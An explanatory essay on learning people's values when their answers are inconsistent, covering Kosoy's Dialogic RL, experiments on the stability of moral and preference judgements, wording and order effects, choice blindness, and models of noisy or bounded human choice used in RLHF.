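# Learning values from users who do not fully know them: inconsistent answers and commitment mechanisms

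## Background: questioning a user who does not fully know their own values

Value learning is the attempt to infer what a person wants from their answers, choices or behaviour, so that an AI system can act on it. People often can't say what they want, or they say different things at different times, so a system that relies on asking them has to decide what to do with incomplete or inconsistent answers.

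Suppose an assistant helps a user plan her work and home life. Her employer has offered her a better-paid job that would keep her at the office most evenings. On Monday, just after she has paid her rent, the assistant asks how much income she would give up for more evenings with her children, and she says she would give up very little. When it asks again on Saturday, she says she would give up quite a lot. The job offer hasn't changed, and her employer wants a reply by the following Friday.

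Researchers represent what a user wants as a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each outcome according to how good it is for her. She may never see some of these outcomes. *Reinforcement Learning with Imperceptible Rewards* gives the example of Alice in Dominica, who donates to the Against Malaria Foundation to save someone in Africa and will probably never observe the result. An AI system therefore can't infer Alice's reward function from her visible satisfaction. It may have to ask her questions, which takes time and effort and can't go on nonstop. One widely used method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, fits a reward function to people's judgements and then trains the AI system to score well on it. If people answer inconsistently, the method has to fit a reward function to conflicting judgements.

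Alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy designed Dialogic Reinforcement Learning (Dialogic RL) to account for this difficulty. In reinforcement learning, a system learns to act so as to collect reward. Kosoy counts the AI as successful if it does about as well as anything could, judged by the user's knowledge state. This state is everything the user believes, whether or not they can put it into words, including beliefs about their own reward function.

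Subjective regret measures how far the AI falls short of that standard. Let a policy π be a rule for what to do in every situation, and let V(π, K) be the total reward that someone with knowledge state K would expect from π. The subjective regret of π is the maximum of V(π′, K) over all policies π′, minus V(π, K). Regret in general is a gap between an agent and a better-informed reference agent, which here knows the user's mind. Kosoy wants a proof that the gap shrinks to zero as the weight the AI gives the distant future approaches the weight it gives the present.

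Suppose the user is 70% confident that evenings at home matter more to her than money. If she is right, staying in her current job is worth 8 to her and the new job 5. If she is wrong, staying is worth 4 and the new job 9. Given her beliefs, staying has an expected value of 6.8 and the new job 6.2. Now suppose the employer would also allow a trial period, which would let her learn which matters more to her but lower the value of either outcome by 0.5. The trial has an expected value of 7.8, because she ends up in the better job either way. An AI that kept her in her current job would have a subjective regret of 1.0, and one that signed the new contract at once would have 1.6.

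So a standard based on the user's beliefs still allows those beliefs to change, since the best policy may be to gather more information. The example also suggests when wavering does harm. Suppose she answers 70% on Saturday and 30% on Monday. The trial is the best choice on both days, so the disagreement does no harm. But if the employer refuses a trial, the best choice is to stay at home based on Saturday's answer and to take the new post based on Monday's.

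An AI held to this standard can still be cleverer than its user, because Kosoy lets the knowledge state refer to computations that the user cannot carry out. For example, the user may believe that her take-home pay would be whatever the tax rules imply, without having worked it out, and the AI can do the calculation.

### How the questioning works

In Dialogic RL, the AI asks questions in a formal language that it can compute with. The language describes a model of the AI's environment, made up of observations, actions, rewards and what Kosoy calls corruption, meaning any process that manipulates the user or damages the information the user gives. The AI might ask for the probability of some statement or the expected value of some quantity. The model also covers the question-and-answer process, so the AI can reason about how the user will respond to a question before asking it.

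Hardly anyone could answer such a question in its formal version. Even the question about the job offer would need formal definitions of income, family time, the period covered and everything else held equal. The AI therefore attaches an annotation that explains the question in ordinary language, and it must also convince the user that the annotation is accurate. The user accepts, rejects or grades the annotation, and answers the question if the annotation is correct and they are able to answer.

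This would be very slow if every question had to define its terms from scratch, so the AI and the user build up a shared vocabulary. They might settle early on what counts as an evening at home, including whether an evening of work email at the kitchen table qualifies, and then use the phrase in later questions. A definition can be given as a rule or through examples. The user can also ask the AI questions in ordinary language. The AI translates each question into the formal language, argues for and against its translation, and answers once the user accepts the translation.

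A question can manipulate the person who hears it, so Kosoy limits how hard the AI optimises its choice of questions. For its other actions, the AI starts with a fairly safe baseline policy, such as doing nothing or imitating a human, and departs from it as it learns.

Kosoy wants to assume as little as she can about the user's competence, and she allows for three kinds of faulty answer:

- An incomplete answer is a refusal to answer. Kosoy either assumes that the questions the user can answer are enough, or lowers the standard, so that the reference agent knows only the answers the AI could actually obtain.
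- A fickle answer is one that the user later changes. The AI believes the later answer over the earlier one, and a commitment mechanism has it ask for an answer to act on when an irreversible step is due.
- Inconsistent answers contradict each other. The AI explains the contradiction to the user and asks for a resolution.

The user with the job offer gave a fickle answer because she answered the same question differently the second time. She would be inconsistent if she told the AI in one sitting that an evening at home is worth more than £200 to her and that she wouldn't give up £100 for one. The categories overlap in practice because a changed answer also contradicts the old one. The AI then has to choose between accepting the newer answer and asking the user about the contradiction. The AI can also skip a question and predict the answer, provided the user's knowledge state is regular enough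 to predict.

One commenter objected that the design had many parts, and wished for a proof that it was the answer to a single formal question. Kosoy wasn't sure that alignment reduces to anything so simple, but she traced most of the parts to assumptions. The AI needs annotations because it doesn't know in advance how its user communicates. It must choose questions carefully because a small fraction of possible inputs can manipulate the user, and it needs a baseline policy partly because the world is not entirely secure. The treatment of faulty answers, including the commitment mechanism, comes from the assumption that users have limited access to their own knowledge state, including their own reward function.

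These assumptions are worth separating because violations of them can look the same from outside. The user's two answers might differ because she misread one of the annotations, because Saturday's wording nudged her, or because she has trouble telling how much the evenings matter to her. A better annotation would fix the misreading but wouldn't help her tell how much the evenings matter. Kosoy suggests that one might formalise limited access by modelling the user as a learning algorithm with some internal source of information, so that people find out about their own values gradually, much as they find out about other things. She does not develop the idea.

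### Limited access and absence

If the user has limited access to her values, she values her evenings at some definite rate but struggles to report it. Alternatively, she may never have formed a view about trading evenings for money, because she has never faced the choice. In that case she has no settled value yet, and she makes up an answer each time somebody asks.

Answers alone may not separate these cases. Suppose the assistant asks ten times and she favours the evenings six times. A user who firmly prefers evenings but misjudges her preference four times in ten could give those answers, and so could a user with no preference whose answers depend on her mood. Asking a hundred times doesn't help, because both descriptions fit a 60–40 split equally well. Any answers that fit a model with a fixed value and a flexible pattern of error also fit a model with no value, in which the supposed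 errors produce all the answers. To tell the cases apart, a researcher has to assume something in advance about what the errors look like. Even if the user thinks for a month and then sticks to one answer, she may have discovered a preference or just formed one.

The difference matters for what an AI should do. If the user has a value but limited access to it, an answer can be wrong, and more time or a better question should bring the user closer to the right one. If the value is absent, no answer can be wrong, and the questioning may help to create the value it was supposed to find. An assistant that always raised the money first could lead the user to care about money, and its records would look as if it had learned a value the user already had.

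Kosoy discusses a closely related problem in a footnote to a later comment. She concedes that users probably lack coherent beliefs even over short periods, and that they may answer many pairs of ordinary, non-manipulative questions differently depending on which the AI asks first. She responds that, to the extent that a user's beliefs are incoherent and so allow several equally plausible interpretations, "learning any interpretation should be good enough."

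That seems right for small matters. It is harder to accept for the job offer, where one interpretation puts the user in the office every evening for years and the other doesn't. Kosoy could reply that if nothing in the user favours either interpretation, neither choice goes against the user's values. This is reasonable, but the AI would have to know that nothing favours either one. A user with a real but weak preference for keeping her evenings free can give the same muddled answers as a user with no preference, and an AI that picked an interpretation at random would override that preference about half the time.

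The formal language leaves room for unsettled values. Kosoy allows it to use several models of value besides an ordinary reward function, including rewards that change with time and rewards under Knightian uncertainty, which no single probability describes. An AI could perhaps record the value of an evening as a range and avoid steps that make sense only at one end of it, though Kosoy doesn't spell this out. She tentatively suggests that only agents that use language may have well-defined values, or at least values defined well enough to extend beyond the life the agent would have led on its own. Even if that is true, a fluent speaker can have no settled view on a particular trade-off.

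### The standing of the proposal

Kosoy sketched Dialogic RL in forum comments. She called it a "preliminary description" and said it was the alignment scheme she then found most promising. She appears to have published neither a proof of the regret bound she wanted nor an experiment with the scheme.

In a follow-up comment, Kosoy gave up the simple version of subjective regret for fickle users, because a person who changes their mind in ways that no rule of belief revision captures has no single knowledge state to measure regret against. Her revision treats the user at each moment as a separate player in a game and removes the need for an explicit commitment mechanism. She also pointed out that the revised bound guarantees nothing if the user's beliefs are too complex for the AI to model accurately.

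Kosoy's more recent work has moved away from Dialogic RL. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda: Status 2023*, an overview of her research programme, describes Physicalist Superimitation, a "hypothesized" protocol for learning a user's values reliably and acting on them. It is the nearest thing to a replacement for Dialogic RL, and it is also unproven. Kosoy has also written a master's thesis that proves regret results for a family of simple repeated-choice problems, using models that assign each decision a set of probability distributions instead of the single distribution a standard model would use. The thesis is relevant to the mathematics she would need, but it does not cover questioning a user.

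Proofs exist for similar set-ups. Kosoy had earlier proved a regret bound for Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning, in which the AI can hand an action over to a human advisor and only the advisor sees the reward. The bound is sublinear, which means that the total shortfall grows more slowly than time and the average loss per step tends to zero. But the user in Dialogic RL cannot see the reward as this advisor can. *Asking for Help Enables Safety Guarantees* (2025) builds on a 2024 result by Plaut and colleagues, who showed that an agent with a limited number of queries to a mentor can avoid irreparable errors, and that doing so is no harder than ordinary online learning, provided the agent can carry lessons over between similar situations. The 2025 paper adds the aim of earning high reward, because an agent can be safe but useless, like a self-driving car that never moves. Both results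 show that a little human help can make an agent much safer, but they assume that the help is good and do not address a mentor whose advice changes from one day to another.

Kosoy posted an opening problem in Dialogic RL for other researchers to try. The AI faces a set of actions with unknown rewards between 0 and 1 and a set of possible questions, and it knows only that the user's beliefs match one of a list of hypotheses. Each round it either takes an action, which ends the game, or asks a question. A "good" question returns a number, a "bad" one returns nothing, and an "ugly" one ends the game with zero reward. The task is to find an algorithm that asks few questions and gets close to the best expected reward under the user's beliefs, or to prove that no algorithm can. The bad questions represent incomplete answers. But the game doesn't include fickle or inconsistent answers, because the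 user's beliefs stay fixed and every good question returns exactly the number those beliefs imply.

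## Measuring how stable a person's answers are

In Kosoy's opening problem, a user who can answer a question always gives the same answer to it, but real people sometimes answer the same question differently. A researcher can measure this by repeating a question in a different form and counting how often the answer changes. The form should differ because a person who recognises the question may just repeat their last answer, and the test would then measure memory. An assistant testing the user with the job offer might put the money first on Monday and the evenings first on Saturday, with a dozen other questions in between.

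Response stability turns that count into a number. If a person answers the same question n times and gives their most frequent answer k times, then

response stability = k / n

Someone who picks the evenings eight times out of ten has a stability of 0.8. With two options the lowest possible score is 0.5, but a person with no preference will usually score higher, because whichever option they happen to pick more often counts as their usual answer. Someone who flipped a coin each time would average 0.62 if asked ten times and 0.75 if asked twice. A score based on only a few answers therefore makes people look steadier than they are.

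*Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 1964 study in which the political scientist Philip Converse compared people's answers to the same political questions at different times. On several issues, the answers correlated so weakly that many respondents seemed to have no stable opinion. Developers who train AI systems on human preferences mostly can't run the same check, because the same person rarely rates the same output twice in the widely used datasets.

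### Choosing between kidney patients

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, ran the test on a hypothetical life-and-death decision. They gave participants short lists describing two fictional patients and asked which patient should get the only available kidney. In the larger of their two studies, each list gave the years of life the transplant would add, the number of elderly dependents, the time spent on the waiting list, the hours the patient could work afterwards and the patient's obesity level.

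Each session contained 60 pairs of patients, and participants could complete up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the patients randomly swapped left to right and the features shuffled from top to bottom. The researchers chose three of the six so that nearly everyone would agree and three so that people would split. They recruited 30 people for one study and 82 for the other, but many dropped out, and the results include only the 19 and 52 people, respectively, who answered at least half the questions.

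On the easy pairs, people gave their usual answer about 99% of the time. On the pairs that divided people, average stability ranged from 85.8% to 89.7%. The paper's abstract reports that 10–18% of answers to controversial cases changed, a slightly wider range than those averages imply. Some people always gave the same answer to a contested pair, while others split their answers evenly. Only five of the 52 people in the larger study gave the same answer every time to all six pairs.

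The response times are evidence against the idea that answers were inconsistent because paid participants clicked through without thinking. People took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice, averaging 13.7 seconds on one contested pair, compared with 9.1 seconds for their usual answer. Complexity doesn't explain much of the inconsistency either, since one of the easy pairs differed on all five features and people still answered it the same way 99% of the time.

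The closeness of a choice predicts its stability better. Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much weight each participant put on each feature, then summed the weighted features to give every patient a priority score. Answers were less stable when the two patients' scores were closer, with a rank correlation of 0.54 between gap and stability on the contested pairs. This makes sense, but it is a problem for anyone trying to learn a person's values. An assistant learns where a user draws the line by asking about close calls, which are the questions she answers least reliably. It learns almost nothing from an easy question, such as whether she would give up all her evenings for an extra £5 a year.

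Some of the inconsistency may also be harmless, because a participant who is indifferent between two patients can pick one on Tuesday and the other on Thursday without having changed her mind. Boerstler and colleagues accept this but add that the patients themselves won't be indifferent to which of them is chosen.

### Checking the rule behind the answers

A participant might start to care more about waiting time and less about life expectancy without changing any of their answers to the six repeated questions. So Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate statistical model to each participant's answers in each session. They used the models to predict the participant's answer to every possible comparison between patients, and checked how often the predictions from two models of the same person matched.

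The models agreed about 80% of the time. Some disagreement is inevitable, because 60 answers aren't enough to determine a rule exactly. To allow for this, the researchers ran the same procedure on an artificial decision-maker that applied one fixed rule without mistakes, and its models agreed about 88% of the time. They read the gap as evidence that people change how they decide from session to session. But a person who follows a fixed rule and occasionally makes mistakes would also produce models that agree less often, so mistakes alone could account for some or all of the gap.

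Models of different people agreed 73–75% of the time, which suggests that participants resembled their earlier selves only slightly more than they resembled strangers. This comparison is also uneven, because the researchers built the models of different people from all of each person's sessions. Those models had far more data, so the true difference between self and stranger is probably larger.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) used a similar design with many more people. Of 1,410 participants, 404 passed the attention checks and completed at least three of the five sessions. These participants compared patients on eight features and saw six repeated pairs twice in each session. On average they changed their answers 6–20% of the time, depending on the pair, and more often when the pair involved more trade-offs. The researchers used each person's answers to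 the other pairs to estimate how close a call each repeated pair was for that person. People again changed their answers more often on closer calls.

They also gave model stability a definition that allows for luck. Take the models fitted to two of a person's sessions, and let them predict the same 10,000 random comparisons. If p is the share of predictions on which they agree and c is the share on which they would agree by chance, then

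model stability = (p − c) / (1 − c)

Model stability measures how often two models agree, on a scale where chance agreement gives 0 and perfect agreement gives 1. Two models that agree on 80% of comparisons, where chance would give 50%, have a model stability of 0.6. Model stability tended to fall as the time between sessions grew, but the relationship was weak (a rank correlation of −0.12).

Keswani and colleagues then split the participants at the median on both measures, so "unstable" in the table below means less stable than the typical participant.

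| Repeated answers | Fitted models | Participants | How they decided over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Started with a fairly simple rule and leaned more and more on their most important feature |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Simplified in the same way, from a more complicated start |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Used many features throughout, with little change |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Used many features and kept changing the weight they gave them |

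AI models trained to predict people's choices did worst on the 153 participants who were unstable on both measures. When the researchers trained a separate small neural network for each person, the error rate was 0.16 higher for this group than for the 147 who were stable on both. For a language model trained on everyone's pooled answers, the difference was 0.05, but that model made more errors than the small networks did for every group.

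Part of this is unavoidable, because if someone gives her usual answer 80% of the time, even a perfect model of her will be wrong one time in five. But in three tests out of four, the error for the doubly unstable group also grew as more questions passed since training. Random slips would have kept the error flat, so at least some of these people seem to have gradually changed how they decided.

The people who simplified their rules over time may have been tired, or they may have worked out what they cared about. Keswani and colleagues concede that choices alone, even over several sessions, don't show which explanation is right. Which answer an AI system should follow depends on the explanation.

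Stable answers also don't show that a person knows why she gives them. Participants who finished all five sessions rated how much each feature had influenced them. The people with the most stable answers had the largest gap between the influence they reported and what the researchers inferred from their choices, apparently because they relied on a few features but claimed to use more. The difference between groups was only borderline significant and disappeared when people ranked the features instead of scoring them, but it is still a reason to treat stability and self-knowledge separately.

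### How much repetition helps

Suppose the user's stability on the job question is 0.86, about the level of the hardest kidney pairs, and that her lapses are independent, so that a slip on one day makes a slip on another no more likely. Two askings agree if she gives her usual answer both times or slips both times:

0.86² + 0.14² ≈ 0.76

She will contradict herself about one time in four, even though she leans clearly one way. An assistant that treated every contradiction as a sign of deep confusion would be wrong about her. If it asks three times and takes the majority, it gets her usual answer when she slips at most once:

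0.86³ + 3 × 0.86² × 0.14 ≈ 0.95

Asking five times would raise this to 98%. For a user with a stability of 0.6, asking three times raises it only to 65%, so repeating a question helps least when she is least sure of her answer.

The same arithmetic can be used in reverse to compare tests that ask a question only twice. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small test of this kind, with the advantage that participants compared pairs of AI responses to queries from their own ChatGPT histories. Ten of them came back three days later and judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. If slips are independent and equally likely on every pair, that corresponds to a stability of 0.80, lower than the average for the contested kidney pairs.

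Ten people are too few for the exact figure to be reliable, and it counts a move from "slightly better" to "about the same" as a change. The split by strength of preference is more useful. People who had called a response "much better" stuck with it 74% of the time, against 59% for "slightly better". Asking users how strongly they feel takes one extra click and gives some idea of whether the answer will last.

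Some judgements are more stable than this. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two AI responses were on a five-point scale, then rated some pairs again after a substantial delay with the order reversed. Every repeat rating was within one point of the original. This is a lenient test, and it measured how annotators judged the texts, not what they wanted. Different annotators also disagreed considerably about overall similarity, with an agreement score of 0.37, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

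*Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) recommends measuring whether people agree with themselves as well as with each other, because this helps to separate ambiguous questions from subjective ones. If each person answers consistently but people disagree with each other, they probably have different views. If the same person keeps giving different answers to a question, the question may be unclear.

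All of this depends on the slips being independent. If the assistant asks three times in one sitting, on the evening after the user has paid her rent, whatever biases one answer will probably bias all three. At the extreme, if her slips last a whole sitting, a majority of three is no better than a single answer, and the assistant is back at 86%. Asking on different days helps, which is one reason to run such studies over two weeks.

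### Errors that repetition preserves

Repeating a question shows which answer a person usually gives to it, but doesn't correct any bias from its wording. Suppose the user would choose the evenings 60% of the time under a neutral wording, but only 40% of the time under the assistant's wording, which happens to mention the rent. A single answer then favours the evenings with probability 0.40, a majority of three with probability 0.35, and a majority of 101 with probability 0.02. Asking more times makes the assistant more confident in a result that its own wording produced.

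Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, set out the general case. They are concerned with workers who compare AI outputs under stressful conditions. Let p be the probability that workers prefer one output when they are not under strain, f the share of judgements they make under strain, and δ the amount by which strain changes that probability. The average judgement then settles at

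p + fδ

With f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, the result is off by three percentage points whether the workers supply a thousand judgements or a million, because more judgements average out random errors but not a consistent bias in one direction.

Workers who share an employer and a schedule may also make similar errors, in which case extra judgements add less information than independent ones would. In an illustrative calculation by Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 1,000 workers in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 inside each group, provide about as much information as 48 independent workers. The two researchers have no direct evidence that strain shifts such workers' preferences, and they present the idea as a hypothesis to test. But the algebra holds for anything that consistently pushes answers in one direction, including a leading phrase.

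Harvey and colleagues use a distinction from measurement theory, in which a measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result and valid if it is correct. Response stability is a kind of reliability. A user who misreads "evenings at home" the same way every time will give perfectly stable but wrong answers.

A researcher has to compare a person's answers to differently worded versions of the same question to detect a wording effect. Ghafouri and colleagues did this with existing data, in which 100 people had rated the harmfulness of various requests to an AI system from 0 to 100. They found three pairs of requests that meant the same thing in different words. In 16.7% of cases, a person's ratings of the two requests in a pair were more than 30 points apart. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safeguards and 0 to another request for much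 the same thing.

Even identical content can get different ratings. In a second dataset, one person rated a chatbot's stock reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which someone had rated the same exchange twice with a gap of at least 15 points. In 25 of them, they judged that the content gave no plausible basis for a preference. In another 14, they thought the person had formed a preference on the spot. They picked the cases because of the gaps, so the cases don't show how common such gaps are.

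*RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), a benchmark for robots that act on their own initiative around people, has every participant answer the same 20 of its 1,800 scenarios more than once. It then gives more weight in the final result to participants whose answers stay consistent. The weighting is meant to reduce noise while keeping real differences of opinion.

People who answer consistently may hold different opinions from people who don't, so removing inconsistent annotators can change the result as well as reduce noise. Ghafouri and colleagues found that the more consistent half of their annotators rated requests about 13 points more harmful than the other half. When they removed the highly inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful flipped for 18.6% of requests. Some of this may come from the scale, since a person who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little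 room to be inconsistent. An assistant with only one user can't filter this way, because it has no more consistent person to rely on.

The order of questions can also affect answers. Ghafouri and colleagues note that psychologists have found that the order in which people see things influences what they choose, just as "90% survival rate" and "10% mortality rate" lead to different choices. The user with the job offer may answer the question about evenings differently if a question about rent has just brought money to mind.

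Randomising the order of the questions stops any one order from dominating, but it can also make the effect of order look like wavering. Suppose she favours the evenings nine times out of ten when a question about her children comes first, and five times out of ten when the rent question does. Pooling the answers gives a stability of 0.70, which makes her look mildly unsure. Separating them by order shows the assistant that a good part of her wavering comes from the order of its own questions.

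### Failing to notice a changed answer

People are poor at detecting these influences by introspection. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) discusses two classic experiments that show this. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson had people choose among four identical pairs of stockings. People preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position as a reason, and they explained their choice by differences that didn't exist. Decades later, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues demonstrated what psychologists call choice blindness. They had people choose between faces and then secretly swapped the chosen face for the other one. People caught only 13% of the swaps at the time, and many gave detailed reasons for a choice they had never made.

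Later researchers borrowed the method of these experiments, changing something that shouldn't matter, or something that should, to see whether the person notices. Wu applied it to comparisons of AI responses. Fifty annotators each picked the better response in 20 pairs. In four of the 20 trials, Wu then showed them the response they had rejected, told them they had selected it, and asked them to justify the choice. The annotators missed 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four of theirs.

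The 91% figure doesn't mean that 91% of the original choices were wrong or random. The annotators had just read two short texts in which they had no stake, the page didn't show the texts side by side, and Wu counted a swap as detected only if the annotator explicitly mentioned it. About 40% of participants showed some sign of awareness, and some wrote justifications that fitted the response they had originally chosen.

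People notice swapped answers more often on subjects they care about. When Hall and colleagues swapped people's answers on moral and political issues, the participants caught between a third and a half of the changes. The user would probably notice if the assistant thanked her for accepting a job she had turned down, but she might well miss it if one of forty smaller trade-offs was recorded the wrong way round. Reading an answer back and waiting for an objection is therefore a weak check. It may also do some harm, because in other experiments that Wu describes, swapped choices influenced what people chose later.

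Wu also tested how much wrong labels damage a reward model, the part of a training system that learns from people's choices to score responses. Wu took about 160,000 existing human comparisons, reversed the labels on a random share of them, and trained reward models on the result. Wu then measured the margin, the average gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected responses. Reversing 16.3% of the labels halved the margin for a model with 86 million parameters, while a model with 2 billion parameters required reversing 32.6%.

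Accuracy, the measure developers usually watch, barely fell at first, dropping 0.9 percentage points with 10% of the labels reversed. Accuracy depends only on which response gets the higher score, so it can change little while the gap between the scores shrinks. A developer could therefore lose much of the information in people's answers without noticing.

It also mattered which labels were wrong. When Wu reversed the 30% of comparisons that were easiest to call, most of the margin remained, but reversing the closest 30% nearly eliminated it. People in the kidney studies wavered most on close calls, so real inconsistency will tend to fall where it does the most damage. But the experiment overstates the effect of ordinary wavering, because Wu reversed all of the closest comparisons, which teaches the model the opposite of what people said, while someone who wavers reverses only some of them.

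### What strangers' choices can show

The participants in the kidney studies were laypeople recruited online, and their answers had no real consequences because the patients were fictional. Boerstler and colleagues say that doctors or kidney patients might change their answers more or less than these participants did, or for different reasons.

Attentive people changed their answers, mainly on close calls, and some did so far more than others. At least some of this pattern probably holds when a person makes decisions about her own life. The rates probably carry over less well. The 14% rate for a hard kidney case is weak evidence of how often the user will change her mind about a job.

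Her answers may be more stable than those of a stranger who considers two fictional patients for nine seconds, because she has thought about her children for years and has some practice at trading money against time. They may also be less stable, because her moods are tied to the subject in a way that a stranger's are not, and her rent is due every month. People who judged responses to their own queries were, if anything, less consistent than the kidney participants, although little depended on either group's answers.

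The published rates may also be too low. Fewer than a third of the participants in Keswani and colleagues' study were included in the results, and people who return for a third session and pass every attention check are probably more careful than those who don't. The sessions also spanned at most about two weeks, while the job could last for years.

A sensible rule of thumb from Boerstler and colleagues is to ask once if it is enough for people to give the same answer 80–90% of the time, or if the answer is likely to be clear-cut. Their example is choosing between a candy bar and a piece of fruit. For a serious decision that is also a close call, they want researchers to repeat the question on different days before relying on the answer. The job offer is such a decision. With a reply due on Friday, the assistant has time to ask perhaps three or four more times, in different words and on different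 days.

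## Choosing a model of why answers go wrong

Suppose the assistant keeps asking, in different words and on different days, and the user favours the evenings over the extra pay 70% of the time. That figure doesn't show how much more she values the evenings, or even whether she values them more. To infer her values, the assistant has to assume something about how she produces her answers, and different assumptions can lead to opposite advice about the job.

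### Random noise around a fixed value

The usual assumption is that each option has a fixed value to the user and that she makes random mistakes, more of them when the values are close. If r(A) and r(B) are the values of two options, the probability that she picks A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model, and AI researchers often call it the Boltzmann model. When two options have equal value, the user has a 50% chance of choosing either one. A gap in value of 1 raises the chance of choosing the better option to 73%, and a gap of 3 raises it to 95%. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) say this assumption is ubiquitous in reinforcement learning from human feedback.

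The assistant can run the formula backwards to get the gap from the answers:

r(A) − r(B) = ln(P / (1 − P))

With P = 0.7, the gap is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. This gap is in units of the user's own noise, so 0.85 could be a strong preference that she reports carelessly or a weak one that she reports carefully.

Now suppose she is distracted on 40% of occasions and answers those questions as if by coin flip. Those answers account for 20 of the 70 percentage points. The other 50 come from the 60% of occasions when she is paying attention, so she picks the evenings five times out of six on those occasions. The gap is then ln 5, or about 1.61, which is nearly twice as large.

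The size of the gap matters when she has to weigh her evenings against something else. Say the new job would also halve her commute, and the assistant puts the shorter commute at 1.2 on the same scale, based on answers she gave attentively. Under pure noise, the commute outweighs her preference for the evenings, and she should take the job. If 40% of her answers were coin flips, she should turn it down. More answers would give a more precise estimate of the 70%, but they wouldn't show which gap is right.

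The assistant can partly check for inattention by asking a few easy questions. Someone who flips a coin 40% of the time can't pick any option more than 80% of the time, however obvious the choice. The participants in the kidney studies gave their usual answer about 99% of the time on easy pairs, so they could have been flipping a coin at most about 2% of the time. But a user's attention may fade during a session, so the assistant would have to spread the easy questions throughout it.

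### False beliefs and impatience

Some mistakes go in the same direction every time. The essay *Learning (meta-)preferences* gives the example of procrastination, an irrationality that doesn't easily fit a model of true preferences plus noise. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) mentions a smoker who lights up every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. A system that treated the smoking as noisy evidence of the smoker's values could predict the smoking very well and still get the values wrong.

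Evans and his co-authors kept the noise but also let their simulated person have false beliefs about the world and a kind of impatience that leads them to abandon plans. They represent impatience by dividing the value of an outcome d days away by 1 + kd, where a larger k means more impatience. With k = 1, $100 today beats $110 tomorrow, because the $110 is worth only $55 today. If both payments are delayed by another 30 days, the preference reverses, since $110 after 31 days is worth $3.44 and $100 after 30 days is worth $3.23. When the thirtieth day comes, the person switches back to wanting the $100.

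The researchers tested this on a person walking through a grid of streets to find lunch. A naive planner sets out for the vegetarian café, passes a donut shop and gives in. A sophisticated planner foresees the temptation and takes a longer route around the shop. After observing someone end up at the donut shop twice and take the long route to the café once, the algorithm assigned a probability of 0.59 to the person preferring the café. An algorithm that didn't model impatience would have concluded that the person preferred donuts and treated the trip to the café as noise.

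Evans and colleagues then showed the same three trips to 50 people, and 54% of them thought the person preferred the café. The margin of error was seven points, so this only weakly supports the algorithm's conclusion. It does show that many people don't assume that someone's most frequent choice is what they value most.

The user's Monday answer could have either cause. She may wrongly think the family can't cover next year's rent on her current salary, in which case her answer reflects a mistake about money and is weak evidence of how much she values time with her children. Or she may give the extra pay too much weight because it would arrive this month, while the harm from the missed evenings would build up over years. The assistant can test the first explanation by showing her the household accounts and asking again. Impatience is harder to correct, because she could know all the facts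 and still overvalue the immediate money.

### When thinking is costly

In the 1950s, the economist Herbert Simon introduced the idea of bounded rationality, arguing that people can't compare every option, so they search until they find one that is good enough. If the user chooses this way and the assistant describes the new job first, she may say yes because the pay and hours meet her minimum. Since she never compared it with her current job, her answer shows only that she finds the new job acceptable, not that she prefers it.

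Later economists treated attention as something people spend where it pays. In models of rational inattention, a person starts with a lean towards one option and pays a cost, λ, for each unit of information she uses to improve on it. Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay showed that under a standard measure of information her choices then follow a modified version of the noise formula:

ln(P(A) / P(B)) = (r(A) − r(B)) / λ + ln(q(A) / q(B))

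Here q(A) and q(B) are how often she would pick each option before thinking about the case. If she starts out leaning 60–40 towards the evenings, that lean accounts for 0.41 of the 0.85, and the difference in value accounts for only 0.44. If thinking took her twice as much effort, she would pick the evenings 65% of the time, and with no thought at all, 60%. So the same user can look more or less committed to her family depending on how tired she is.

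People often know when they haven't thought enough. Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber asked participants how sure they were that their decisions were the best ones for them, and called their doubt cognitive uncertainty. The less sure people were, the more their answers bunched around a middling value. Suppose the user's middling guess for the price of anything domestic is £50, and she gives her own view 60% of the weight and the guess 40%. She would price an evening worth £150 to her at £110, and one worth £30 at £38. An assistant that took these prices literally would underrate what she cares about most. Asking how sure she is of each price would give it some basis for correcting them.

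### A user who is still finding out

In all the models so far, the user's value is fixed and her answers scatter around it or are biased away from it. But she may still be working out what she wants while the assistant is asking. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) models this case as a simple game. In a bandit problem, someone repeatedly picks from a set of options with unknown payoffs, like a gambler facing a row of slot machines. Here, the person suggests an option in each round, a robot decides which option to take, and the person sees the payoff. The robot sees only her suggestions, so it has to learn about her reward from them.

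If the person knows what she likes and only makes occasional mistakes, the robot can give her the option she suggests most often, and its total losses stay finite however long the game lasts. The same method can fail badly with someone who is still learning. Suppose she tries a new option once, has bad luck and goes back to her old one. The robot keeps providing the old option because she keeps suggesting it, so she never gets the evidence that would change her mind. Chan and colleagues proved that this can continue forever. They also proved that if the person most often suggests whichever option has the best record so far, the robot can bring the average loss down to zero by making her retry every option from time to time, less and less often.

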